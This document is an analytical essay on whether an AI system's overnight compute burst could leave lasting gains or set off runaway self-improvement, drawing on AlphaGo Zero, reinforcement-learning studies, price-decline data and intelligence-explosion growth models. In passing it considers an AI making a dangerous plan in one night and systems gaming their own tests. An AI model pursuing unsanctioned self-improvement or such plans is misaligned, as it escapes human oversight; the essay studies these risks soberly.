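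### Proofs, programs and plans

A finished result doesn't change the system itself, but later work can build on it. In Lean, a new proof can apply an existing theorem in a single line, however much compute the theorem took to prove. After the burst, the system can prove whatever follows easily from the hard theorem, but it is no better than before at finding another proof of that difficulty. Similarly, if a developer deletes a specialist copy, such as the ones AlphaProof trained for single problems, later proofs can still use the copy's results, but the remaining system is no better at finding proofs that hard.

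The system may not even be able to read the whole proof. For example, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude announced in November 2026 has 17.4 million lines of Lean. At ten tokens per line, that is 174 million tokens, so a system with a million tokens for a task could read less than 1% of it. The system can still use the theorem, which takes only the statement, but it can't adapt the method to a neighbouring problem unless somebody has written a short account of the main ideas.

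Programs are easier to reuse, since a system can run one without understanding it. TTT-Discover wrote a GPU program for TriMul that performs the operation about 18% more times per second than the best human entry. If a burst produced a similar improvement in the software that runs the model itself, the system could generate more tokens on every later task with its ordinary budget.

A plan that depends on other people keeps less of its value. Suppose it has 20 steps, each with a 10% chance of something the plan doesn't cover. The system then has only a 12% chance of finishing without improvising, and improvising means repairing a plan that it couldn't have made with its ordinary compute. It could use the burst to prepare for more possibilities, but they multiply quickly. If each of the 20 steps can turn out in three ways, there are 3.5 billion possible sequences, and 2.9 trillion tokens would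 allow about 830 tokens for each. A dangerous plan made in a single night is therefore most worrying if it is short, or if the system can keep thinking at the same scale while carrying it out.

### Notes

Notes can help with problems that the burst didn't solve. Suppose a problem has a thousand equally promising approaches, and an ordinary run has time to try ten. Its chance of trying the right one is 1%. If a burst has ruled out 990 and recorded which, the next ordinary run can try all the rest. The weights haven't changed, but the system can now solve a problem that it would almost certainly have failed to solve before the burst.

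A record of ruled-out ideas helps later runs only if the burst ruled out the right ones. If an agent gives up on a good idea after a careless attempt and writes "doesn't work", every later run may skip it.

The system also has to find and read its notes on an ordinary budget. If it uses a tenth of a million-token budget for reading, it can take in 100,000 tokens, which is one token for every 29 million that an overnight burst on the largest site would produce. A searchable library can hold far more, but the system then has to recognise which entry is relevant to its current problem. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, written lessons did about as well as changing the weights, but those lessons were short and practical, and the model used them on the task they came from. General notes on how to do good mathematics would have to help with problems unlike the ones they came from, which is harder.

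Some skills are also hard to write down. People have long passed on what they know about the board game Go through patterns, proverbs and books, but a beginner who has read all of it still plays badly. A strong player sees at a glance which moves deserve attention. To give a model that kind of skill, a developer generally has to change its weights.

### AlphaGo Zero

The best-measured case of a gain moving from run-time compute into the weights is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned entirely from games against itself. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) rated the finished program with and without search. Without search, the network processed each position once, played the move to which it gave the highest probability, and reached an Elo rating of 3,055. With search, using five seconds per move on four TPUs, the same network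 reached 5,185.

Elo ratings translate into expected results. A player who is d points behind can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

of the available points. A player 200 points behind should win about one game in four. The gap of 2,130 points means that the network alone would win about one game in 211,000 against the same network with search.

Nobody played that many games, because the ratings come from a chain of matches between programs of intermediate strength. The exact number therefore means little, but the formula predicts results well over smaller gaps. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version. That gap predicts 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo Zero won 89, though those games had much longer thinking times.

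In the program's self-play games, a search of 1,600 steps took about 0.4 seconds. At that speed, a five-second search would run about 20,000 steps, or perhaps half as many with the larger final network. The network alone evaluates one position per move, so the search was a burst of at least 10,000 times the ordinary compute. Each doubling of compute added about 150 points on average.

Search also supplied the training data. For every position, the network gives a probability p for each move and a forecast v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search starts from these estimates, tries out moves and replies, and visits the promising ones most often. Its visits give a second set of probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does. When the game is over, the rules determine the actual result z. Training then changes the weights to reduce

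(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is smallest when the network predicts the result correctly, and the second when its move probabilities match those of the search. The third keeps the weights θ from growing too large.

Suppose the network gives a quiet move a probability of 2%, but the search finds that the move wins and makes half its visits there. Training then raises the network's probability for that move, and for similar moves in similar positions, towards 50%. In the next game, the network gives the move a high probability from the start, so the search can use the same 1,600 steps to look further ahead, which produces better moves to train on.

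The network began with random weights, so all of its 3,055 points came from this process. That rating is 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 by searching with 176 GPUs. At that gap, the network would be expected to win more than a third of its games against AlphaGo Fan while evaluating each position only once. Some of this strength came from better network design. Silver and colleagues found that two design changes were worth about 600 points each when the program played with search.

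After 40 days of training and 29 million games, however, AlphaGo Zero was still 2,130 Elo points stronger with search than without it, because every improvement in the network also improved the search that used it. AlphaGo Zero is good evidence that a system can keep part of what extra compute gave it when it returns to its ordinary budget. It also suggests that a developer who distils the results of one burst can still gain from the next.

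But AlphaGo Zero learned from a great many small bursts. The software updated the weights from 6.3 billion sampled positions, and the search behind each took well under a second. A burst that puts a whole data centre behind one theorem produces, at best, one proof to learn from. Its intermediate results add more material, like the 30,300 smaller theorems in Anthropic's separate project on Fermat's Last Theorem, but they all concern the same problem. Concentrating the compute gives the best chance of one extraordinary result, but a developer who wants a lasting, general improvement in the model would do better to split the night's 2.9 trillion tokens among 100,000 problems. Each would then get 29 million tokens, or 29 times the ordinary budget.

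Go is also unusually easy to learn in this way because the rules determine who won, every game produces new positions, and looking ahead nearly always leads to a better move. A language model that thinks for longer about politics won't necessarily reach better conclusions.

### The same loop in language models

Forethought traces this procedure to three groups who found it independently in 2017: DeepMind; Thomas Anthony and colleagues, who called it expert iteration; and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who described it as amplification followed by distillation. Amplification is any way of getting better answers from a model by running it for longer, such as search or having many copies divide up a question. Distillation trains a model to give those answers directly. Christiano was interested in safety and hoped to start from a system that people could trust and keep that trust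 through each small step.

In the simplest version for language models, the model makes many attempts at each of a large set of problems, a verifier picks out the correct attempts, and the developer trains the model on them. A model that used to solve a problem once in a hundred attempts may then solve it, and others like it, on most attempts. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers works in much the same way, but it usually also makes failed attempts less likely.

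Forethought also suggests a slower route. A developer could use compute-heavy runs to write proofs and programs, keep the good ones, and add them to the text it uses to train its next model from scratch. No checker exists for essays, so the model could write many drafts, revise them over several rounds, and keep those it rates as most original and free of errors.

The second suggestion is riskier because distillation preserves mistakes as easily as insights. If a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, a vote among many attempts will usually pick that answer. A developer who trains the model on the result will teach it to give the wrong answer almost every time, so it will do worse on that question than it did before with its ordinary amount of compute.

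Developers also use large reasoning models to train small ones. DeepSeek, for example, trained a model with 7 billion weights on long chains of reasoning generated by its much larger R1 model.

How much a model can absorb depends on its size. Ruiloba Portilla cites research that found a critical size below which a model never learns the rare and complex tasks in its training data, however much data it gets, because the common tasks use up its capacity. The most valuable discoveries of a burst are likely to be rare and complex. The published models in Ruiloba Portilla's data have been shrinking relative to the size that would make training most efficient, by about half every 15 months. Small models need less compute to generate training data, but they may also hold less of what a compute-intensive run finds.

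Outsiders can't tell how far the leading companies have taken this loop. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the conditions for it are in place but that public data don't show whether anyone is running it.

### How much training keeps

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) came close to testing retention in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared base models with the same models after reinforcement learning. They gave both up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. If a perfect verifier picks out the correct attempts, 256 attempts by the base model amount to a small burst. A single attempt by the trained model then shows how much of the burst's performance has become available at the ordinary compute budget.

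Training greatly improved the model's first attempts, but it kept only part of what the base model could do with many attempts. Yue and colleagues tried six reinforcement learning algorithms on a set of competition mathematics problems. With each algorithm, the trained model's score on one attempt stayed more than 40 points below the base model's score on 256. This gap somewhat overstates what training failed to keep, because the base model's score on 256 attempts also includes lucky guesses.

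More surprisingly, the base models overtook the trained ones when both had enough attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. Longer training widened the gap. As training continued, the share of training problems that the model solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

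Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning of this kind makes a model more reliable at what it could already do and adds no fundamentally new ways of reasoning. On one mathematics competition, the base model could solve almost every problem that the trained model could. The researchers also read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems in one collection to see whether it had merely guessed. It had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution contained correct reasoning throughout.

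If this held for bursts, training on the results of one burst would make the system better on its ordinary compute budget but leave it with slightly fewer problems that the next burst could solve. In AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, the network and the search improved together.

Distillation from a stronger model gave a different result. The small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each was given. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can learn new patterns of reasoning from a teacher. This is encouraging for a company that wants to transfer a large system's abilities to a small one. It is weaker evidence about a model that learns from its own burst, because R1 was far larger and had knowledge the small model lacked.

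### More reliable or more able

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* argues the opposite, and its full title ends with "Beyond the Base Model" as a direct reply. This 2026 paper uses a curriculum, meaning that the order or difficulty of the training problems is chosen. There is good reason to expect a curriculum to matter, because ordinary reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does occasionally. Training on easier problems can raise the model's chance of solving a hard one from practically zero to a level high enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

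AlphaProof learned from easier variants in this way. Its main training phase shows that reinforcement learning can add abilities, since the final network did better with little search than earlier versions did with far more. AlphaGo Zero is an even clearer example because it started from random moves. Yue and colleagues don't dispute such cases, but they contrast them with language models and limit their conclusion to current methods.

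Their own experiments were small by the standards of the leading companies. Most of the models had between 7 and 32 billion weights, and one of the programming models had trained on only 12,000 problems. The models answered in one go, with no chance to run code and react to the result. Letting the model make 32 attempts per problem during training, instead of 8, slightly improved its results when it was tested with many attempts. It still didn't overtake the base model, but the improvement suggests that the training recipe matters.

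The distinction between gaining a new ability and becoming more reliable at an old one blurs on long tasks. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will complete the task about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises its reliability to 98% per step, it will succeed 36% of the time. The model has learned no new step, and enough attempts would have produced a solution before the training, but for anyone who uses the system on an ordinary budget, this is a new ability.

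I therefore expect training on a burst's successes to extend what a system can do with ordinary compute, especially on long tasks with steps it can already do some of the time. The evidence that this training also raises the limit of what the next burst can achieve is strong for games and formal proofs, but mixed for language models in general.

### How soon ordinary budgets catch up

Even if a developer keeps nothing from a burst, later systems will reach the same performance at lower cost. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, starting in 2023. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year.

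A burst that uses 20 times the ordinary compute costs about 20 times as much. An ordinary budget, measured in dollars, catches up when the price of the same performance has fallen by that factor. For a burst of size B, this takes

log B / log 13

years. In AISI's tests, 20 times as many tokens raised the best models' time horizon on hacking tasks from about two hours to 14. If prices for such tasks fall as fast as those on Roodman's benchmarks, a developer will be able to offer the 14-hour horizon at the old two-hour price after 14 months.

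Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of the study, that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold per year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold per year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra briefly, until competitors arrive. The last column of the table assumes that the rate slows evenly over those two years and then stays at 4.7-fold.

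| Size of burst | Time to catch up at 13-fold per year | With a fast start and a later slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 14 months | 10 months |
| 1,000 times | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 2.9 million times (largest site, 16 hours) | 5.8 years | 7.8 years |

The last row goes far beyond the data, which cover about three years. It also holds only if later models can eventually match the burst's performance.

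These figures mostly describe new models. Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, the test of graduate-level science. At the end of January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could reach that score for about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, a new model rather than a cheaper version of o3, did equally well for 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, separated the two effects with a panel of posted prices for 3,208 models. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price per token of a given model fell by only about 7% a year. At that rate, the same model would take 43 years to become 20 times cheaper. Zhu found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about 40% a year, entirely because more capable models entered the market at similar prices. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence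 Capital*, estimate a fall of about 70% a year and also attribute it to new models.

List prices may not reflect all the savings, because a developer can run an old model more efficiently without charging less. Hardware improvements give a rough estimate of these savings. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia's GB300 does about 37 times as many operations per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which works out to about 1.5 times more each year over nine years. At that rate, it would take seven and a half years for the same budget to buy 20 times as much compute, enough to sustain a 20-fold burst. Better software for running the same weights would shorten that time.

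Zhu's estimate that prices fall 40% a year is much slower than Roodman's thirteenfold drop, partly because they measure different things. Zhu tracks the price per token across the whole market, while Roodman tracks the cheapest way to finish a task, so his figures include savings from models that need fewer tokens. Zhu's data on the cost per task cover only 14 of the 87 models that Roodman's kind of estimate depends on, so they neither show a clear decline nor rule out the one Roodman found. Roodman's measure fits the catch-up question better, but it may overstate how quickly open-ended work gets cheaper. As one commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out, such work also needs retries, checks and a person to approve the result, and these costs probably fall more slowly.

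The model that had the burst may never benefit from the catch-up. Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop serving a version after a median of 16 months, about when a successor would match a 20-fold burst. Users leave a version because better models appear, not because its own answers get worse. On the marketplace they studied, a leading version's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks.

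The capability a developer carries into its next versions lasts longer than a single version. Zhang and colleagues estimate that it loses between 39% and 50% of its value per year, compared with 96% for a single version. This capability could include a burst's results, but also better data, better algorithms and more experienced staff. If a successor running on its ordinary budget matches an earlier burst, that alone is not evidence that the burst contributed anything. To find out, a developer would have to train two successors in the same way, one with the burst's output and one without it, and compare them on problems that were not part of the burst.

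## Whether the gains of one run can feed on themselves

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog how fast a loop of self-improvement could run. Yudkowsky expected a single project to get far ahead of the rest of the world once its AI could improve its own design. Hanson expected AI to advance as most technology does, through many small improvements that firms copy and buy from one another, so that no project gets very far ahead.

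Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, quote a later paper in which Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion to last "months or years, or days or seconds". Their own forecast, written for Forethought, is more modest. They base it on a growth model, which can also be used to work out what a loop would need to finish in one night.

### The growth model

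Economists use models of this kind for technological progress in general. Let A be the level of AI software, which here includes training methods, data and the programs around a model, but not the chips. Let E be the research effort that goes into improving it. Software then grows at the rate

(dA/dt)/A = k A^(−b) E^c.

The left side is the proportional growth rate, such as 5% a month, and k is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent b describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 0.25, doubling the software level slows growth by 16% for the same effort. The exponent c describes how much growth speeds up with more effort. If c is 0.3, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by only 23%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and must share chips for experiments.

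While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more or better researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(c − b), and each doubling takes 2^(b − c) times as long as the one before. Growth accelerates if r = c/b is above 1. At r = 1, software grows exponentially, and below 1 it keeps improving but its growth rate falls.

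The ratio r is also the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, which researchers can check against history.

### How Forethought estimated r

Davidson and Houlden start from Epoch AI's data on computer vision, where training became 2^1.4 times as efficient each time the number of researchers doubled. They then make five adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
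|---|---|
| Starting point, computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also gives more capable models | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training phase count too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware with easy new improvements to find | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

They take 1.2 as the median and allow a factor of three either way, from 0.4 to 3.6. They treat equal ratios within that range as equally likely, which puts 58% of the probability above 1 and leads to their estimate of about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate. Most of the adjustments are judgements, and if just one of them were 20% too high, correcting it would lower the median to exactly 1. The model therefore shows that acceleration is plausible, but it gives little reason to prefer 60% to 40%.

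The forecast also depends on how fast software improves at the start. Davidson and Houlden imagine an AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. For a company with 1,000 researchers, they estimate this would take about 10^21 FLOP per second, which is the peak speed of a million H100s. This is roughly the compute of an overnight burst on the largest site, but it would be available continuously. They use surveys of AI researchers and a simple formula to estimate that software would then improve between 2 and 32 times as fast as it did from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8.

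Finally, software can't improve forever. They suppose that such an AI takes 10^28 FLOP to train, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. That leaves room for about four orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of improvement before AI learns as efficiently as people do, and they widen this to between two and six. They add another four to ten because AI could learn from far more and better data than any person, and its design wouldn't be bound by a brain's physical limits. Their separate guesses for these advantages added up to as much as 14, which they cut to 10 to avoid counting the same gain twice. The total is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude, which they describe as the largest uncertainty in the model.

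In the simulations, r falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit. With the median values, r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the limit, or a little under two orders of magnitude. By then each doubling takes about 86% as long as the first, so in the median case the feedback makes progress only about a sixth faster, and nearly all of the acceleration comes from the eightfold jump at the start.

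Software improvements compress at least three years of AI progress into one year in 57% of all the simulations, and at least ten years into one in 18%. These changes would be enormous, but they are forecast to happen over months and years.

### Fitting the loop into sixteen hours

A generous version of the model for a burst sets c to 1, so that twice the effort always doubles the pace. With r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.891 times as long as the last. An endless series of doublings then lasts

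1 / (1 − 0.891) ≈ 9.2

times as long as the first. For the whole series to fit into sixteen hours, the first doubling has to take less than 1 hour and 45 minutes.

Davidson and Houlden's own median for c is 0.3, which makes the acceleration gentler and the requirement stricter:

| c | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Longest first doubling for a sixteen-hour series |
|---|---|---|---|
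| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.97 | 33 minutes |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.89 | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.74 | 4 hours 9 minutes |

The last row uses the most favourable values in their ranges.

They assume that AI software has recently doubled every three months. Training efficiency alone doubles in eight or nine months. They shorten this to six months to include improvements made after the main training phase, then to three because a more capable model is worth more than the same model at a lower price. If AI researchers speed this up eightfold, the first doubling takes about 11 days, and sixteen hours of work improves the software by 4%. With a 32-fold speed-up, the highest in their range, the first doubling takes almost three days, and sixteen hours of work improves the software by 18%.

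Even with c = 1, a runaway night would need research to go about 1,250 times as fast as it has recently. Stopping after ten doublings, rather than continuing endlessly, would still make software about a thousand times better, but it hardly lowers the required speed. Ten doublings take 6.3 times as long as the first, so the first would still have to take no more than two and a half hours.

Training experiments take much longer than 1 hour and 45 minutes unless they are small. The trillion-weight model takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so a million H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need three and a half days. An experiment with 1% of that compute would take the same site 50 minutes. The site could run two of these one after another in 1 hour and 45 minutes, but it would have no chips left to run the AI researchers needed to analyze the results.

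A developer could run thousands of much smaller experiments instead, and many useful ideas first show their value at small scale. But some improvements that work in small models fail in large ones, and a system that relies on its new software for the next step needs to find out which ones fail.

### The time each generation takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, so software starts getting better immediately and each tiny gain helps find the next at once. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord instead models improvement in separate steps, where a system has to finish one trip around the feedback loop before the next trip can benefit from it. Ord calls the time each trip takes the generation time.

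If every generation takes the same time, ability can't become infinite in a finite time, however much each generation adds. Suppose each AI system squares the ability of the last. After five generations of three months each, ability is very large but still finite, and the sixth system takes another three months.

Ord proves that ability goes to infinity by a fixed date only if the total time for infinitely many generations is finite and the gains in ability add up without limit. If the first generation takes half an hour, the second a quarter of an hour and so on, infinitely many fit into one hour. Generations that take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of an hour and so on also get shorter, but their total time grows without limit, so ability doesn't reach infinity by any fixed date. The size of the gains matters much less, because a constant gain per generation is enough when the total time is finite, and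 no gain is large enough when it isn't.

Ord finds that the shrinking generation time is the part of the loop that drives the most explosive kind of growth. He shows this using a mathematical limit in which ability becomes infinite, though nobody expects that to happen in reality. He thinks developers are very unlikely to bring generation time anywhere near zero. If it instead reaches a floor, and each generation improves ability by a fixed proportion, growth speeds up for a while and then settles into a fast exponential until it runs into some other limit.

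In the sixteen-hour calculation with c = 1, the twenty-first doubling takes 10 minutes. Training a leading model currently takes about three months, so training one in 10 minutes on the same chips would require training to be about 13,000 times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden consider a related problem in a variant of their model, where some of each improvement goes into shortening training instead of making the AI more capable, and their forecasts hardly change. But they ask about progress compressed into a year, which is long enough for several training runs, and a night is too short for even one at today's length.

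Other loops are quicker. In Ord's examples, a cycle takes decades for a new method of making chips, months for better training, and seconds for changes to the software around a model. A burst can use only the loops that finish a cycle within minutes or a few hours. Ord expects such short loops to run out of improvements early if everything else stays the same, because each changes only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

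### Chips that think and chips that run experiments

AI researchers and their experiments compete for the same hardware. In Davidson and Houlden's formula, with their median value, research effort is proportional to the square root of the product of thinking and experiments. A developer that divides its chips equally between the two gets the most research effort. If it puts 99% into thinking, research effort falls to a fifth of that, and if it puts everything into thinking, as Galvanic does with Sable, the formula gives zero.

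That is too harsh, because a good researcher can learn something from old results. How far thinking can replace experiments is the main point in dispute, and economists express it through a parameter called ρ. When ρ is zero, more thinking always helps, though with diminishing returns. When it is negative, a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on the pace of progress, even with unlimited researchers of unlimited ability. If thinking and compute have equal weight, the ceiling is

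2^(−1/ρ)

times the present pace. Epoch AI has pointed to a study of American manufacturing, where ρ is about −0.4. In AI research that value would limit the pace to about six times today's.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI research is less constrained than a factory. The manufacturing studies compare labour-to-capital ratios that differ by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change the ratio by many factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter ones. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed that if every researcher at a company were as good as its best, progress would be about six times as fast. Better researchers can choose more informative experiments, run them at smaller scale, and stop the hopeless ones early.

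A new algorithm that halves the compute a model needs also lets the same chips test twice as many models of that ability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that their number stays fixed. Forethought replies that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, which reduced the number of such experiments the world could run.

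Its best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. It gives a 10 to 40% chance that software alone could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software) by a factor of 100,000 within a year.

These replies are fairly strong for a loop that lasts months, but they help much less for a single night. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times the present pace. Even at −0.1 it is 1,024 times, still short of the 1,250 needed for a runaway in one night. Forethought also expects that AI researchers would first have to reorganise their work to suit plenty of thinking and little compute. It suggests they might do this in days or weeks, which is still longer than the burst.

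There is little direct evidence on ρ. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated how far thinking and compute can replace each other at leading AI companies. The two were strong substitutes in their first model, but strong complements when they allowed for the growing size of leading experiments. In that second case, more thinking would bring almost nothing without more chips. Optimists and sceptics disagree about which model is right, so the estimates don't help settle the dispute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents a later model that leaves out compute for experiments and covers only when AI can take over the human share of the work.

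Companies have begun to shift chips from experiments to AI reasoning. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). The share was probably still small, but a company wouldn't make that change if it believed that moving any chips away from experiments would slow its research.

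### Measured speed-ups

The best evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from METR, which sent staff to Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

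The factor fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80%.

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of AI progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Software progress depends on both thinking and experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers have to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy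 improvements sooner.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, estimates that a smaller boost would produce the same result. Under his formula, in which thinking matters slightly more than compute, researchers would have to work 3.5 times as fast for overall progress to double. To estimate the actual boost, he starts with Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and nothing else has sped up, their total output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. He lowers this to about 2.5 because AI writes longer code than people, and because people now ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand.

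Cotra and Kwa disagree by a factor of almost three about what doubling the pace requires, but they agree that a large gain for researchers produces a much smaller gain for the models. This weakens the burst argument. Under Cotra's rule, the pace rises only with the square root of the amount of thinking, so AI researchers would have to think about 1.6 million times as fast as today's researchers to speed up software progress 1,250-fold without more experiments.

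METR's result doesn't show that r is above 1. A useful tool can raise the pace once even if each further improvement is harder to get. The number of chips Anthropic has also multiplied over the same period, whereas the model's condition for acceleration assumes that it stays fixed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) stresses another METR finding, that nothing at Anthropic yet looks like a bottleneck or a strong diminishing return. This is some evidence that the pace will rise further, but it comes from a speed-up of about two times, and the obstacles in the growth model mostly appear at much larger speed-ups.

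Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the strength of the feedback loop. Training efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so a given percentage increase in research yields roughly the same percentage increase in efficiency. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 raises a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index by about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, each additional point must therefore make AI research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain at around 9%, three-fifths of what is needed, based on the speed-ups engineers have reported since coding agents appeared.

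They warn that both the data and the model are very uncertain, and see signs that the return is rising. METR published its findings two months later, and if Cotra is right about how much faster researchers now work, 9% may already be too low. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that AI can't yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that this ability isn't inevitable but could come soon.

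### Practice outside the data centre

Even a loop that works perfectly might improve only the skills a system can practise on a cluster of chips. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI gets good at what it can practise, and that nobody has recorded the practice material for most valuable work. The internet contains a lot of finished code, but for negotiation or politics it mostly contains descriptions and advice. Reed suggests that training on these is like training a chess program on commentary without any games.

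Better learning methods don't help if the relevant data don't exist. Reed thinks a simulation doesn't help much either, because its designers would already have to know how customers, voters or opponents will react. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, so a system that improves itself against its own tests may get better at the tests and little else. Reed points out that software project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one popular coding benchmark.

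Forethought replies that AI researchers could look for a better way of learning. A method that learns quickly from few examples in the data centre would very probably do so outside it too. The system could also check its progress on some real tasks. Part of software progress is getting the same ability from less data, so forecasts that extend the software trend don't assume a growing supply of data.

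Reed doubts that anyone could perfect a general learning method without a wide range of real problems to test it on. This seems too strong, since people learned to learn in one environment and do quite well in others. But learning quickly from people would help Sable only after the burst, because it has no contact with people during its night in the data centre.

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that matter in the economy. In their model, the narrow abilities can accelerate without the broad ones. An example would be a night of self-improvement that led to much better code but only slightly better judgement about people.

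### Changing the method instead of the model

One feedback loop is short enough to run in a night. A system can change how it thinks without any training, by rewriting its own instructions, keeping better notes, dividing the work differently among its copies, or learning to drop bad ideas sooner. Each new generation then takes only as long as the system needs to try the change on some problems. Thinking and experiments also largely stop competing for chips, because the system tests its method whenever it works on a problem, as long as it can tell whether its answers are right.

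In the story, Sable improves in this way when it thinks about how to think. Anthropic's Fermat project succeeded only after the agents got a shared map of the work, which shows how much a method can matter. But people built the platform that supplied the map, and the agents didn't go on to invent a series of further improvements of the same size.

Cunningham and colleagues describe why such a series might stop. Suppose that half of the compute a problem takes goes into badly organised search and the other half into steps that only a better-trained model could shorten. Even a perfect search method would then only double the system's efficiency. Similarly, if the software that runs a model already uses half of what the chips can do, it can improve by at most a factor of two. They expect AI to cause "growth spurts" of this kind, in which one part of the system improves quickly until the others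 hold it back.

Improving the method could do more if it made the system a better researcher. Better judgement about which experiments to run would save compute on every later step, including the training of the next model. The survey's sixfold gain from having only the best researchers suggests that the benefit would be large. But most of it would come over the following weeks, as the system ran the experiments it had chosen.

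Whether a loop of this kind runs away depends on how quickly its gains shrink. Suppose two systems each revise their methods once an hour, sixteen times in a night, and the first revision makes both 50% better. After an hour, their results are the same. If every later revision brings the first system another 50%, it ends the night more than 650 times better than it began. If each revision brings the second system half the percentage gain of the one before, it ends 2.4 times better and would never get much beyond that, however long it ran.
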